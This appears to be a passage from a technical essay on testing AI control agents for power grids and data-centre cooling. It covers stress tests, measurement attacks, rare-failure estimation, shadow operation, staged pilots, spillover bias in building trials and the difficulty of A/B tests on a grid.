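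Cooling plants also have sharp thresholds. In Pan and colleagues' data-centre model, the cooling equipment removes less heat per unit of electricity as the outdoor air warms. Suppose the servers give off 10 MW of heat and the cooling can draw at most 2.5 MW of electricity. If each megawatt of electricity removes 4 MW of heat at 35°C but 3.5 MW at 40°C, the plant can remove just the required 10 MW at 35°C and only 8.75 MW at 40°C. At 40°C the room would keep warming unless the agent postponed some computing jobs, and a test at 35°C would not reveal this.

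Testers can also re-enact a past blackout. They first run the simulator with the operators' recorded actions and check that the blackout happens. A simulator in which the solar plants near Odessa stayed connected would fail this check. Testers then run it again with the agent taking control at several points before the collapse, because the agent might prevent it if it takes over that morning but can do little with seconds left. They should also vary the timing, place and size of the faults, since developers can tune an agent to a published sequence of events.

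*Assured autonomy* proposes a learned generator that turns random numbers into plausible combinations of renewable output, demand and correlated outages. The generator could produce thousands of variants, but it would learn its correlations from data, so they would be least reliable for the emergencies with the fewest examples.

### Outages that the agent has not trained on

A full N-k test, which simulates every combination of k failed components, becomes impractical as k grows. A grid with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs of failures and 20.8 billion triples. At one second per simulation, the triples alone would take about 660 years. Testers therefore concentrate on failures likely to happen together, such as two lines on the same towers, and on a sample of the rest.

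Testers can also keep some outages out of the training data and use them for testing. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova did this with a 14-substation network in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). They trained neural networks to copy expert programs that simulate every available switching action and choose the best. The training data covered the intact grid and the grid with any one of six lines out, while the test data covered the grid with one of two other lines out.

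A plain neural network matched the expert's choice in 76.6% of test cases with familiar grid layouts, but in only 34.7% of those with unfamiliar layouts. For a graph neural network, whose structure follows the grid's connections, the match rate fell from 78.5% to 65.1%.

The effect on the grid looked much smaller. When an opponent disconnected a line for four hours twice a day, the plain network completed 86% of days with familiar outages and 84% with unfamiliar ones. The graph network completed 88% of both. de Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions often work, so a choice that differs from the expert's need not cause a failure.

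But the unfamiliar outages were also easier. An agent that did nothing completed 54% of those days, compared with 47% for the familiar outages. A fairer comparison is with a graph network that had trained on the two lines in question, which completed 93%. Without that training, the graph network fell about 5 percentage points short of that figure, and the plain network about 9. The training data also left out every day that the experts failed to complete, so the networks had no examples from the worst days.

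Agents trained by trial and error can do far worse. On another version of the 14-substation network, van der Sar and colleagues tested 12 variants of a standard reinforcement-learning agent against an opponent that cuts lines. None completed an episode, and all survived only about 5% of the steps. In Malik's tests, the ordinary agent lasted 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions but 50 after a forced outage.

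The reward used in training may help agents withstand disconnections. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compares agents rewarded only for keeping line loads low with agents also rewarded for switching less and staying near the standard layout. With up to two random disconnections a day, the second group lasted almost 40% longer. With up to four a day, the advantage fell to 24%. The study selected the agents in the second group by how long they lasted, which may account for part of the difference.

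Some stress tests are impossible for any agent to pass. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes an agent that simulates its ten most promising actions with lines disconnected one at a time, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. The check omits one line because losing it always starts a cascade within three steps. Omitting it makes sense when ranking actions, since none of them would prevent the cascade. Testers should still report the line, because a grid that cannot survive its loss does not meet the N-1 requirement under any controller.

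### Bad measurements and lost commands

The tests by Tjhay and colleagues, which corrupt an agent's measurements but leave the grid itself alone, separate two qualities. Robustness is how well performance holds up during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Their main robustness measure is the reward lost,

Σ R_k(undisturbed) − Σ R_k(disturbed)

summed over the steps k of a run. Besides survival time, they count the actions that change, and divide the reward by the number of actions, because an agent may keep the grid running only by switching far more often.

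With random measurement faults, the agent usually kept more than 90% of its undisturbed reward and survival time but needed more actions. It also withstood small shifts in every reading that were calculated to make its preferred action look worse. An attacker that had learned when and how to interfere cut reward, survival and reward per action to below 30% of normal. The attacker changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps, while the heaviest random faults changed 34.

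Random faults are therefore a poor substitute for deliberate attacks. However, the learned attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number, which an operator's error checks might catch. The result does not show that subtle changes alone would do as much damage.

To assess resilience, Tjhay and colleagues measured how long the reward took to reach its lowest point after a disturbance began, and how long it then took to reach its highest subsequent point. In one example, the decline lasted about 190 steps (16 hours) and the recovery about 110 (9 hours). They also measured how long the grid took to return to its closest match with an undisturbed run. This took an average of 1,057 steps (about 88 hours) after the learned attacks, compared with 288 to 452 steps after the other disturbances.

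A recovery time can mislead because the highest later reward may still be well below the original level, so testers need to report that reward too. They also need pass marks, which Tjhay and colleagues leave for future work with the people who would decide whether to use the agent.

Training an agent against attacks helps, but it may not protect the agent from stronger ones. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trained one agent against an attack that alters the measurements in a single calculated step, and another against a stronger attack that refines the change over several steps. The second agent also coped with the weaker attack, though with about 40% more switching, while the first did not compensate for the stronger attack. Testers should therefore include attacks that the developers did not use in training.

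Commands can fail too. Suppose the agent orders the northern stations to cut output by 100 MW and the city station to raise it by 100 MW, but the order to the northern stations gets lost. The grid now has 100 MW too much generation, a problem it did not have before. A stress test can drop, delay or repeat each command in turn and check whether the agent detects that the stations have not done what it ordered.

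### Letting a program search for failures

Testers who choose every scenario by hand will miss combinations of conditions they didn't think of. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that search for failures. The tester defines a failure, such as any unmet demand, and lists possible disturbances. The program runs the simulator, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses that to choose the next disturbances. It treats the agent as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

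Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the usual reward for the searching program, or adversary:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x_t | s_t), where p is the probability of disturbance x_t in state s_t.
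- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is how far the system was from failing.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.

On a grid, d could be the number of megawatts by which the most heavily loaded line stayed below its tripping point. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose that on a given day lines A and B each have a 0.001 probability of failing, the demand forecast has a 0.05 probability of being 8% too low, and these events are independent. A blackout follows if both lines fail, or if line A fails and the forecast is 8% too low. The first sequence scores log(10⁻⁶) = −13.8 and the second log(5 × 10⁻⁵) = −9.9, so the adversary learns to produce the second.

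Sitorus and colleagues used this method to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. The adversary steers several other ships; an earlier version that steered only one had found only near-collisions. The adversary may choose only waypoints that bring each ship closer to its destination, because a ship that kept swerving towards the ship under test would cause collisions from which we could learn little about real traffic. An adversary in a grid test needs similar restrictions, or it will disconnect everything.

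The method also worked after Sitorus and colleagues replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version, which suggests that it could be used to compare an agent with an incumbent. Testers have to run the search separately against each system. If they look for failures only in the agent and then replay those cases on the incumbent, the agent will look worse than it is, because every case was chosen to expose the agent's weaknesses.

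Such searches often find the same failure repeatedly, which is their main drawback. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they tend to settle on the most likely or most severe failure and leave the others unexplored. Testers can start the search from many different states, or penalise disturbances that resemble failures already found. Even with these changes, testers cannot tell from a list of failures how often they would happen.

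### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling, which earlier reweighted recorded days, can also estimate a failure rate from deliberately dangerous simulations. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real operation and q(x) its probability in the test. For N simulated days, with F_i equal to 1 if the agent fails on day i and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

P = (1/N) Σ w_i F_i, where w_i = p(x_i) / q(x_i)

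*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) gives a short proof that the importance sampling estimate is unbiased. A scenario is drawn with probability q and weighted by p/q, so q cancels and leaves the true probability p.

Suppose an emergency has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per day, and the testers make it happen on 10⁻¹ of simulated days. Each emergency then has a weight of 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻³. In 1,000 simulated days the agent meets about 100 emergencies, and suppose it fails in 30 of them and on no other day. The estimate is

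P = 30 × 10⁻³ / 1,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per day

or about one failure in 90 years. In 1,000 ordinary simulated days, the testers would expect 0.03 failures and would probably see none. They would need a million days to expect 30. The standard error of the estimate is about 18%, which gives an approximate 95% range of one failure in 67 to 141 years.

That range covers only failures in emergencies. Each of the 900 ordinary days has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11, so one failure on an ordinary day would add 0.0011 to the estimate, 37 times as much as all 30 emergency failures. Even with no failures in 900 ordinary days, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.33% per day, or roughly one failure a year.

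Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that takes this into account:

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here P̂ is the estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With β = 0.05, the bound in the example is 0.96% per day, about 320 times the estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, and cutting that term to 3 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 320,000 simulated days. A simulator as fast as PowerZooJax could run that many in minutes, but a detailed simulation of inverters and relays would take longer.

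Dietrich and colleagues keep W small by always drawing some tests from normal conditions. If a share α of tests comes from the dangerous region and the rest from normal conditions, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). To find the dangerous region, they use a statistical model to choose new tests near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. In a car-following example, where failures clustered near that boundary, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the bound from ordinary sampling.

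More simulation gives a better estimate of how often the agent fails in an emergency, but it does not correct a wrong value for p, the assumed probability of an emergency. That value depends on weather records, equipment data and judgement. The example multiplies p = 10⁻⁴ by the 30% of emergencies in which the agent fails. If emergencies are really ten times as common, the agent will fail about once in nine years, even though the simulated results are the same. Ten years of records without an emergency are still consistent with one every 3.3 years, and so with a failure every 11 years.

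DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, employs one of the paper's co-authors. Its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same work for a general audience. It says the result depends on an adequate simulator and a suitable description of normal operation, but argues that this conditional evidence is still valuable if the assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge. In practice, testers could publish failure rates for a range of emergency probabilities instead of a single rate.

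### Handing control back in an emergency

An agent does not have to solve every emergency if it can hand over control safely. *Assured autonomy* treats monitoring, escalation and fallback rules as part of the design, so they need their own stress tests.

The agent, or a separate monitor, first has to recognise that conditions are unfamiliar. Testers can mix ordinary days with constructed emergencies and count missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of emergency days and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. If emergencies occur on one day in 10,000, staff will get about 105 false alarms for every correct one. They will get only three or four false alarms a year, which may be tolerable. If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute check instead, they will get about three a day and will probably learn to ignore them.

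De Jong and colleagues tested agents with a simpler trigger, in which a neural network hands over to a conventional program when a line exceeds its limit. The program simulates the available actions and picks the one that leaves the grid best able to withstand the loss of any line. With unfamiliar outages, these combined agents completed 94% to 96% of days, compared with 84% to 88% for the neural networks alone and 93% for the conventional program alone.

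This is good evidence for a fallback, but the test conditions were favourable. The program needed about five seconds per decision on a small grid and could test its choices in the simulator, while a control room needs minutes to respond. The trigger also responds only to overloads, so it might not have activated before the Iberian blackout, when voltage rose on lightly loaded lines.

Handover must also leave the operator enough time to act. Suppose protection disconnects line A after 15 minutes of overload. The agent detects the overload at its next step, five minutes in. The operator then takes six minutes to understand the alarm and choose redispatch, and the power stations take five more to respond. The remedy takes effect after 16 minutes, one minute after the line trips. Testers should measure the operator's response time in drills with real staff, including at night and with other alarms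 sounding, because the average time for a rested operator who expects the test will underestimate the real delay.

The agent has to leave the grid in a state from which someone else can recover. It may have emptied the batteries, used up the reserves or switched substations into a layout the operators have never run. Testers can check this by stopping the agent at many points in a simulated run, especially the worst ones, and letting the incumbent continue. They count how often the incumbent restores N-1 security within, say, 30 minutes, and compare that with runs in which the incumbent was in control throughout.

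In the line A example, the agent that always switches would do badly on this test. If it stops while 900 MW is flowing south, the operators have to immediately redispatch at least 50 MW to restore N-1 security. Operators may find it easier to take over from an agent rewarded for staying near the standard layout, even if that agent saves less money.

### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

The main objection to stress testing is that it covers only conditions testers can imagine and simulate. An automated search finds new combinations of disturbances, but people list the disturbances and build the simulator. The search cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot produce, such as the solar disconnections near Odessa.

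Gaps in the list also distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose the agent fails in 30% of simulated emergencies, but half of all real emergencies are of a type missing from the simulator, and the agent fails in every one of those. It would then fail in 65% of real emergencies, and the test results would not show the difference.

Defenders of stress testing can reply that its purpose is to find failures, and one realistic failure is enough to show that an agent needs more work. Both Corso et al. and Sitorus et al. accept that these searches cannot prove a system is safe, though Corso et al. say that further testing without a failure increases confidence. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model has no failures, but it considers every possible behaviour, which often makes it impractical for large systems. Its proof would also cover only the model, so it would not hold for the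 real system if the model left out a relay setting that mattered.

Testers can rely less on imagination by simulating effects without specifying their causes. Before the Odessa event, for example, a tester could have removed 1,340 MW of generation from randomly chosen sites and watched how the agent responded, without any theory of why the generation was lost. The same approach works for a sudden rise in voltage or a group of substations that stops reporting. These tests show how large a shock the agent can withstand, but without a known cause, testers have little basis for estimating how often such a shock will occur.

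## Shadow operation and controlled pilots

A live plant contains the relay settings, sensor faults and staff habits that a simulator leaves out, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Live tests can therefore expose errors that no stress test would find. They also put equipment and customers at risk, so operators usually give a new agent authority in stages. A utility might set out the stages as follows for the agent that relieves line A (the thresholds are only examples):

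| Stage | Start when | What the agent may do | Way back | Move on when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow operation | The agent has passed its simulator and stress tests | Read live data and log its choices, with no means of sending commands | Switch the agent off | 99.9% of choices arrive in time over 60 days, and engineers have fixed the cause of every impossible command |
| Advice | Dispatchers have practised with the agent in a training simulator | Recommend actions that a dispatcher accepts or refuses | Hide the recommendations | Costs fall across all hours with advice, including those when dispatchers refused it |
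| Bounded control | Staff have rehearsed taking over | Switch one substation between approved layouts, at most twice a day | Automatic return to the incumbent, or a button in the control room | The saving exceeds a margin fixed in advance, and every takeover drill succeeds |
| Wider scope | The agent has met an agreed list of conditions, such as a heat wave and a planned line outage | Control one more substation at a time | Return to the previous scope | Each addition passes the same tests |

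At every stage, the log should record the data exactly as the agent received it, when it arrived, the agent's version, its choice, the effect it predicted and what the incumbent system did. In an advisory trial, the log should also record how the dispatcher responded to the agent's advice and why. Once the agent sends commands, the log should also show whether the equipment carried them out.

### Running alongside the incumbent

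Shadow operation first tests the data feed. Archived measurements have often been cleaned, whereas live ones can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. For example, if the sensor on line A stuck at 480 MW while the real flow climbed to 540 MW, the agent would do nothing. Engineers reading the log would then learn that the agent needs a check for frozen readings.

Engineers should next check whether the agent's choices arrive on time. If an agent acts every five minutes and 99% of its choices arrive on time, about three a day are late. These probably cluster in storms, when alarms slow the data network and the agent has more remedies to compare, so engineers should look at delays in the busiest hours separately from the average.

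Shadow operation also reveals absurd choices, such as ordering more power from a station that is shut for repairs. If the agent disagrees with the incumbent on 5% of its choices, engineers have about 430 disagreements to review after 30 days. They can show both choices to experienced operators without revealing which one came from the agent. Because operators tend to prefer familiar actions, it also helps to run the disputed cases through a simulator. A month without an absurd choice is still compatible with a rate of one every ten days, by the same bound that applies to failure-free days.

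Shadow operation cannot test how the plant responds to the agent's actions. As with replayed records, each new reading follows from the incumbent's action, so after a year the log might contain hundreds of decisions by the agent to switch the substation but no measurement of what switching does. Engineers can compare the agent's predictions with the flows that followed the incumbent's actions, but the chiller models that ignored their action inputs would also have passed that check.

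An agent that reacts to the results of its own commands may also behave differently in shadow operation than it would in control. Suppose a cooling agent commands a 1°C drop in water temperature, measures no change because the command was never carried out, and commands a further 1°C drop every five minutes. After an hour, it would be commanding water 12°C colder. Testers can avoid this by giving the agent the incumbent's actual settings at each step. The agent should also start from the equipment's current settings when it first takes control. Engineers call a handover without a sudden jump "bumpless transfer".

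### Advice that operators can refuse

In an advisory trial, operators decide which of the agent's recommendations to carry out. Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations. Eighty would each save €500, and 20 would each cost €3,000 because they cause trouble on another line. Dispatchers accept 70 of the good recommendations and two of the bad ones. The 72 accepted recommendations save a net €29,000, or about €400 each. If the agent had carried out all 100 itself, the plant would have lost €20,000.

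The €29,000 is a real benefit that the agent and the dispatchers produced together, so it is a good reason to keep the arrangement but not to remove the dispatchers.

The trial may also understate what the agent could do, because dispatchers may refuse good recommendations that look unfamiliar. They may also accept more advice when the grid is calm. Calm hours cost less whoever is in control, so comparing accepted hours with refused hours would credit the agent with savings that came from calm conditions.

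Testers can remove much of this bias by randomly choosing the days on which dispatchers see the advice. They then compare all the days with advice, including any refusals, against all the days without it. This measures the effect of offering advice. Estimating what the agent would do alone still requires a simulator, because the refused recommendations were never carried out.

When the acceptance rate rises, dispatchers may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped checking its recommendations. To find out, testers can insert some wrong recommendations in a training simulator and count how many the dispatchers catch.

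### California's outage-review assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has moved an advisory tool called Genie from trial to daily use. Genie checks requests to take power stations and lines out of service, mostly for maintenance. OATI, a software company that already supplied CAISO, built Genie from several agents with separate tasks, such as finding similar past outages and flagging discrepancies in a request.

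Latitude Media described the trial in mid-2025. OATI first spent several months meeting more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked, then trained the tool's models on past outages and operating procedures and wrote synthetic test cases. By July, operators were testing four agents one at a time. The plan was to run the agents in parallel next, then integrate them in stages into the existing outage software by December. Testing the agents separately makes errors easier to trace, but faults in how they work together can appear only in the later steps.

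In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan set out CAISO's conditions for the trial: operators would keep the final decision, and any new capability would need testing, review and executive approval. They said the prototype had performance targets but did not publish them. The first measure would be the time staff spend reviewing requests, but when Latitude Media reported on the trial, CAISO was still working out how long a review took without the tool. Requests peak in spring and autumn, so a baseline from July could understate the work in those seasons.

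At the end of 2025, CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot and gave no results in a short passage of *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025). By mid-2026 the tool was in production. According to Khuhro, a senior executive at OATI, it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Searches for procedures and circuit diagrams that used to take minutes now take seconds.

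These figures measure the software's speed. Khuhro estimates that human review takes about 40 hours for each day of outages, but does not say how much of that work remains with the tool in use. The account also gives no error rate. When someone asked the industry panel how to test for critical events that a model misses, the answer was to compare the model's output with conventional methods and to keep people as a second line of defence.

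How good that second line is depends on how the tool changes the reviewers' work. Suppose that reviewers alone catch 90% of faulty requests, and that the tool flags 80% of them. If reviewers confirm every correct flag and catch a share x of the faults that the tool missed, the combined rate is

0.8 + 0.2x

This exceeds 90% only if x is above one half. If reviewers skim unflagged requests and catch a quarter of the remaining faults, they finish sooner, but the total falls to 85%. A trial that measured only review time would record this as a success.

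### Acting within limits

A separate, simpler system should enforce the bounds of a controlled pilot, so that a fault in the agent cannot remove them. That system also needs to act early enough for the incumbent to recover. Suppose the cold air in a server room must stay below 25°C, the room warms by 0.5°C a minute when cooling is too weak, and detecting the problem and restoring the incumbent take three minutes in total. The trigger then has to be no higher than

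25 − 0.5 × 3 = 23.5°C

A lower trigger is safer, but it takes control away from the agent more often.

Tight limits can leave a pilot with almost nothing to test. In the line A example, the other lines can together carry 850 MW if line A fails, so a cautious operator would let the agent rely on switching alone only when less than 850 MW is flowing south. But line A does not overload until the flow passes 833 MW. The agent could therefore relieve an overload by switching alone only between 833 and 850 MW, and a successful pilot would provide very little evidence about stronger flows.

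Switching back to the incumbent system also needs testing, and the incumbent's software must keep running on current data throughout the pilot. Some actions are hard to undo, so it is usually better to start a pilot with actions that staff can reverse within minutes.

If the incumbent takes over whenever conditions become difficult, the agent will be in control only during the easy hours. Testers should therefore include every hour of the trial in the results, including the hours after a takeover, and report how often takeovers happened. Otherwise an agent could improve its average by failing early enough that the incumbent handles the worst hours.

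### From four cooling units to the whole room

In 2024, Zhan and colleagues expanded their agent's control over cooling in stages in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. The incumbent system used PID controllers, a standard type that adjusts each unit according to how far a local measurement is from its target. The operator first let the agent set the fans and water valves on only four units in a room, then on six after good results, and finally on all of them.

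The operator would not tolerate overheating, so the team compared its agent with riskier methods on a separate small installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the other learning methods cut energy use but breached the temperature limit. A test on one unit can reveal such faults, but not how 11 units affect one another.

In the production rooms, Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by the air-cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

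| Controller and dates | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent, 5 and 6 May | 4.42% and 4.32% | 6.03% and 6.04% |
| Agent, 7 to 9 May | 3.62% to 3.68% | 5.16% to 5.19% |
| Agent, 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Agent with all units, late October to mid-November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The reported savings of 14% to 21% come from this comparison, with the largest in the last row. However, the incumbent was measured for only 14 hours in each room, about six months before the final runs, so a change in season or in the temperature of the water entering the units could explain part of the improvement. In separate three-hour sessions, the saving also tended to grow with the number of units the agent controlled, which supports the view that wider authority helped.

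A longer comparison in Room B is more convincing. The agent controlled four units for 14 days from 17 June, and the incumbent controlled the same units for 14 days from 2 July. The agent used less cooling energy at every level of server load, with a larger advantage at higher loads, and both controllers kept the cold air below 25°C. The trial switched controllers only once, so a difference between June and July could still account for some of the gap. Alternating the controllers repeatedly would make that less likely.

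The agent never breached a temperature limit in 2,000 hours of operation. That is a good record for a pilot, but it is still compatible with an average rate of one breach every four weeks.

The measure also leaves out energy used outside the server room, including by the pumps and chillers that supply its cooling water. The agent generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so a 10% reduction in speed saves about 27% of its power, but the extra water can increase the energy used by the pumps and chillers. Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be marginal, and it may well be, but the saving in Room A was only about 5 kW. If the pumps and chillers serving that room drew 100 kW, a 5% increase in their power use would cancel the saving.

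### What field trials in buildings have found

Many other teams have tested advanced controllers in buildings, and their results show how much a trial's design can affect the reported saving. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests of heating, cooling and ventilation. They judged that 71% of the papers used protocols that may give unreliable estimates. To pass, a test had to compare the new controller with measurements of the old one, cover a whole building or a large part of it, and last at least seven days.

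About a quarter of the tests compared real energy use under the new controller with simulated use under the old one. These tests reported higher average energy and cost savings than tests with a measured baseline, in both homes and commercial buildings, but there were too few of them for a reliable statistical test. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest two causes. A building model's error is often as large as the 10% to 20% saving that researchers hope to find. Researchers also tune these models by hand, so they could unintentionally make the old controller look worse.

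They then set aside the tests with simulated baselines and compared the rest by the share of the building under control. After removing most of the tests on small parts of buildings, they compared short tests with long ones. All these averages give more weight to longer tests:

| Saving | Tests more open to bias | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, commercial buildings | 27% when controlling part of the building | 13% when controlling all of it |
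| Cost, commercial buildings | 26% when controlling part | 12% when controlling all |
| Energy, homes | 25% when controlling part | 23% when controlling all |
| Cost, homes | 22% when controlling part | 17% when controlling all |
| Cost, homes | 57% in tests under a week | 22% in longer tests |

The difference in commercial energy savings was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The two groups of tests took place in different buildings with different equipment, so this does not show that partial control doubles the reported saving in any given building. But the direction is the same in every row, and there is a physical reason for each difference.

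Short tests can overstate a new controller's savings because a building stores heat in its walls and floors. Suppose a building needs 1,000 kWh of heat a day and the new controller saves 10%. The controller also lets the rooms cool slightly, which releases a one-time 600 kWh from the walls. A three-day test would show a saving of (300 + 600) / 3,000, or 30%. A 30-day test would show (3,000 + 600) / 30,000, or 12%. When the old controller returns, it has to replace the 600 kWh.

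A battery can distort a grid pilot in the same way. If the agent starts a one-day trial with 100 MWh in storage and ends with none, and power costs €80 per MWh, the agent appears to save €8,000. Testers can correct for this by returning the battery to its starting level before they add up the costs.

Among the tests that passed all three filters, homes saved an average of 22% on energy and 16% on cost, and commercial buildings saved 15% and 13%. Individual energy savings ranged from -0.4% to 60.4%. Only 9% of all the papers gave a confidence interval, so it is hard to tell how much of that range reflects real differences between buildings.

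Only 13 papers reported anything about the cost or difficulty of installing and maintaining the controller. In one commercial building, the work took 239 person-days. Without this information, an owner may be unable to judge whether an agent is worth buying, even if a pilot shows that it saves energy.

### Savings that a neighbour pays for

Partial control can mislead through spillover, an effect of the agent on parts of the system outside the boundary of the test. If an agent lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next to it, and their heaters have to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derived the size of this error and worked through a simulated example. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

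In the example, an agent controls a quarter of a building's floor area during five cold days, and the incumbent holds the rest at a constant temperature:

| Heating cost | Incumbent everywhere | Agent in one zone | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled zone | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 (18%) |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 (−4%) |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 (1.5%) |

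Some of the fall from 18% to 1.5% comes from dividing by the cost of the whole building. The building's saving in dollars is also only a third of the saving on the controlled zone's bill. For each degree that the agent lowers the temperature, 45 watts less heat escapes outdoors from the controlled zone and 90 watts more flows in from the rest of the building. The zone's heater can therefore produce 135 watts less, but the other heaters have to produce 90 watts more, so the building saves only 45 watts.

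More generally, let α₁₂ be the heat that flows between the two zones for each degree of difference, and α₁₀ the heat that flows between the controlled zone and the outdoors. The controlled zone's bill overstates the true saving by

E = α₁₂ ∫ a(t) [T(t) − T̃(t)] dt

where a(t) is the price of heat, T(t) is the controlled zone's temperature under the incumbent and T̃(t) is its temperature under the agent. If prices change slowly, E divided by the true saving is simply α₁₂ / α₁₀. Here that is 90/45, or 200%, close to the 195% in the simulation. For a room with no outside walls, α₁₀ is zero and the whole apparent saving is false.

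Testers can avoid the error by metering the whole building, or subtract E from the result. The subtraction needs an estimate of α₁₂, which is hard to measure accurately. Among the 46 commercial-building papers that covered only part of a building, Khabbazi and Kircher found none that explicitly allowed for heat from neighbouring zones.

The error depends on how the agent saves money as well as on the building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a two-storey house with heat pumps over a 90-day winter, with the agent on the first floor only. When electricity prices varied by time of day, the first floor saved $103 and the whole house saved $62, so the first-floor figure overstated the whole-house savings by 65%. With a flat price, the first floor saved $83 and the whole house saved $29, an overstatement of about 185%.

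Under the varying price, the agent earned much of its saving by heating the floor in cheap hours and letting it coast through expensive ones. That draws less heat from upstairs than keeping the floor cold all day. If r is the saving from shifting heat in time divided by the saving from lower temperatures, the relative overstatement becomes

(α₁₂ / α₁₀) / (1 + r)

In this house, α₁₂ / α₁₀ was 1.9 and r was also about 1.9 under the varying price, which gives the 65%. Both studies are simulations with simplified heat flow, and Khabbazi and Kircher recommend testing the theory in field experiments.

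A pilot on part of a grid could face a similar problem, because switching the substation moves 90 MW from line A onto other lines. Suppose some of that power overloads a line in a neighbouring operator's area, and the neighbour redispatches 50 MW at €30 per megawatt-hour, which costs €1,500 an hour. The agent's owner records a saving of €3,000 an hour from avoiding its own redispatch, but the two areas together save only €1,500. If the neighbour had to redispatch more than 100 MW at that price, the agent would raise total costs while its owner still recorded a saving.

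Spillover can hide risks as well as costs. An agent in one area might keep 50 MW less in reserve because it can draw on its neighbours in an emergency. The pilot would look safe as long as the incumbent systems in neighbouring areas kept their usual reserves. If ten areas adopted the same agent, the system could be 500 MW short, and a pilot in one area would not have revealed the shortfall.

Although a building owner can extend a trial to the whole building, no operator would give a new agent control of an entire interconnected grid for a test. The practical alternative is to measure effects beyond the area the agent controls. Neighbouring operators can share their redispatch costs, line loadings and reserves during the pilot, and engineers can run the N-1 calculation on a model that includes those areas. They should repeat this each time the pilot expands, since an effect too small to notice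 with one substation may matter with 20.

### Easy sites and mild seasons

Owners have good reasons to run a first pilot at a plant with reliable sensors, spare capacity and willing staff. They may also choose a plant where the incumbent controller performs badly, because that plant has the most to gain. However, a 20% saving over a badly tuned controller does not imply the same saving over a well-tuned one. It is fairer to list the suitable plants in advance and choose among them at random, or to include at least one that the developer would have preferred to avoid.

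The time of year has a similar effect. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 MWh in each of six mild months and 300 MWh in each of six hot ones. An agent saves 20% in mild weather, when it can run equipment more slowly, but only 5% in hot weather, when everything has to run near full power. A spring pilot would show a 20% saving, but the saving over the whole year would be 210 MWh out of 2,400, or 8.75%. The pilot would also overstate the agent's safety, because the plant has the least room for mistakes in the hot months.

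Trials in buildings seldom include both heating and cooling. In the review by Khabbazi and colleagues, only three of 52 residential tests and 17 of 154 commercial ones did. The review found no clear relationship between climate and savings among the more reliable tests, but there were so few of them, and weather reporting was so uneven, that it could easily have missed a real one.

A pilot's end date should therefore depend on which conditions the agent has encountered. For a cooling plant, the owner might require 20 days above 35°C and one chiller failure. For the line A agent, the owner might require two planned line outages and a week of peak winter demand. If a mild year passes without these conditions, the owner can extend the pilot or limit the agent's authority to the conditions it has already handled.

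## A/B tests that alternate the agent with the incumbent controller

To measure what an agent saves, testers need to know how the incumbent would have performed under the same conditions. Websites make this kind of comparison with A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor version A or version B. With thousands of visitors in each group, differences between people mostly cancel out, so any large gap between the groups comes from the version they saw.

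A power grid's customers can't be split between the agent and the incumbent, because a substation has only one layout at a time and that layout affects the flow on every line. Giving each controller its own area doesn't solve the problem either, because each controller's actions would also affect the other's area.

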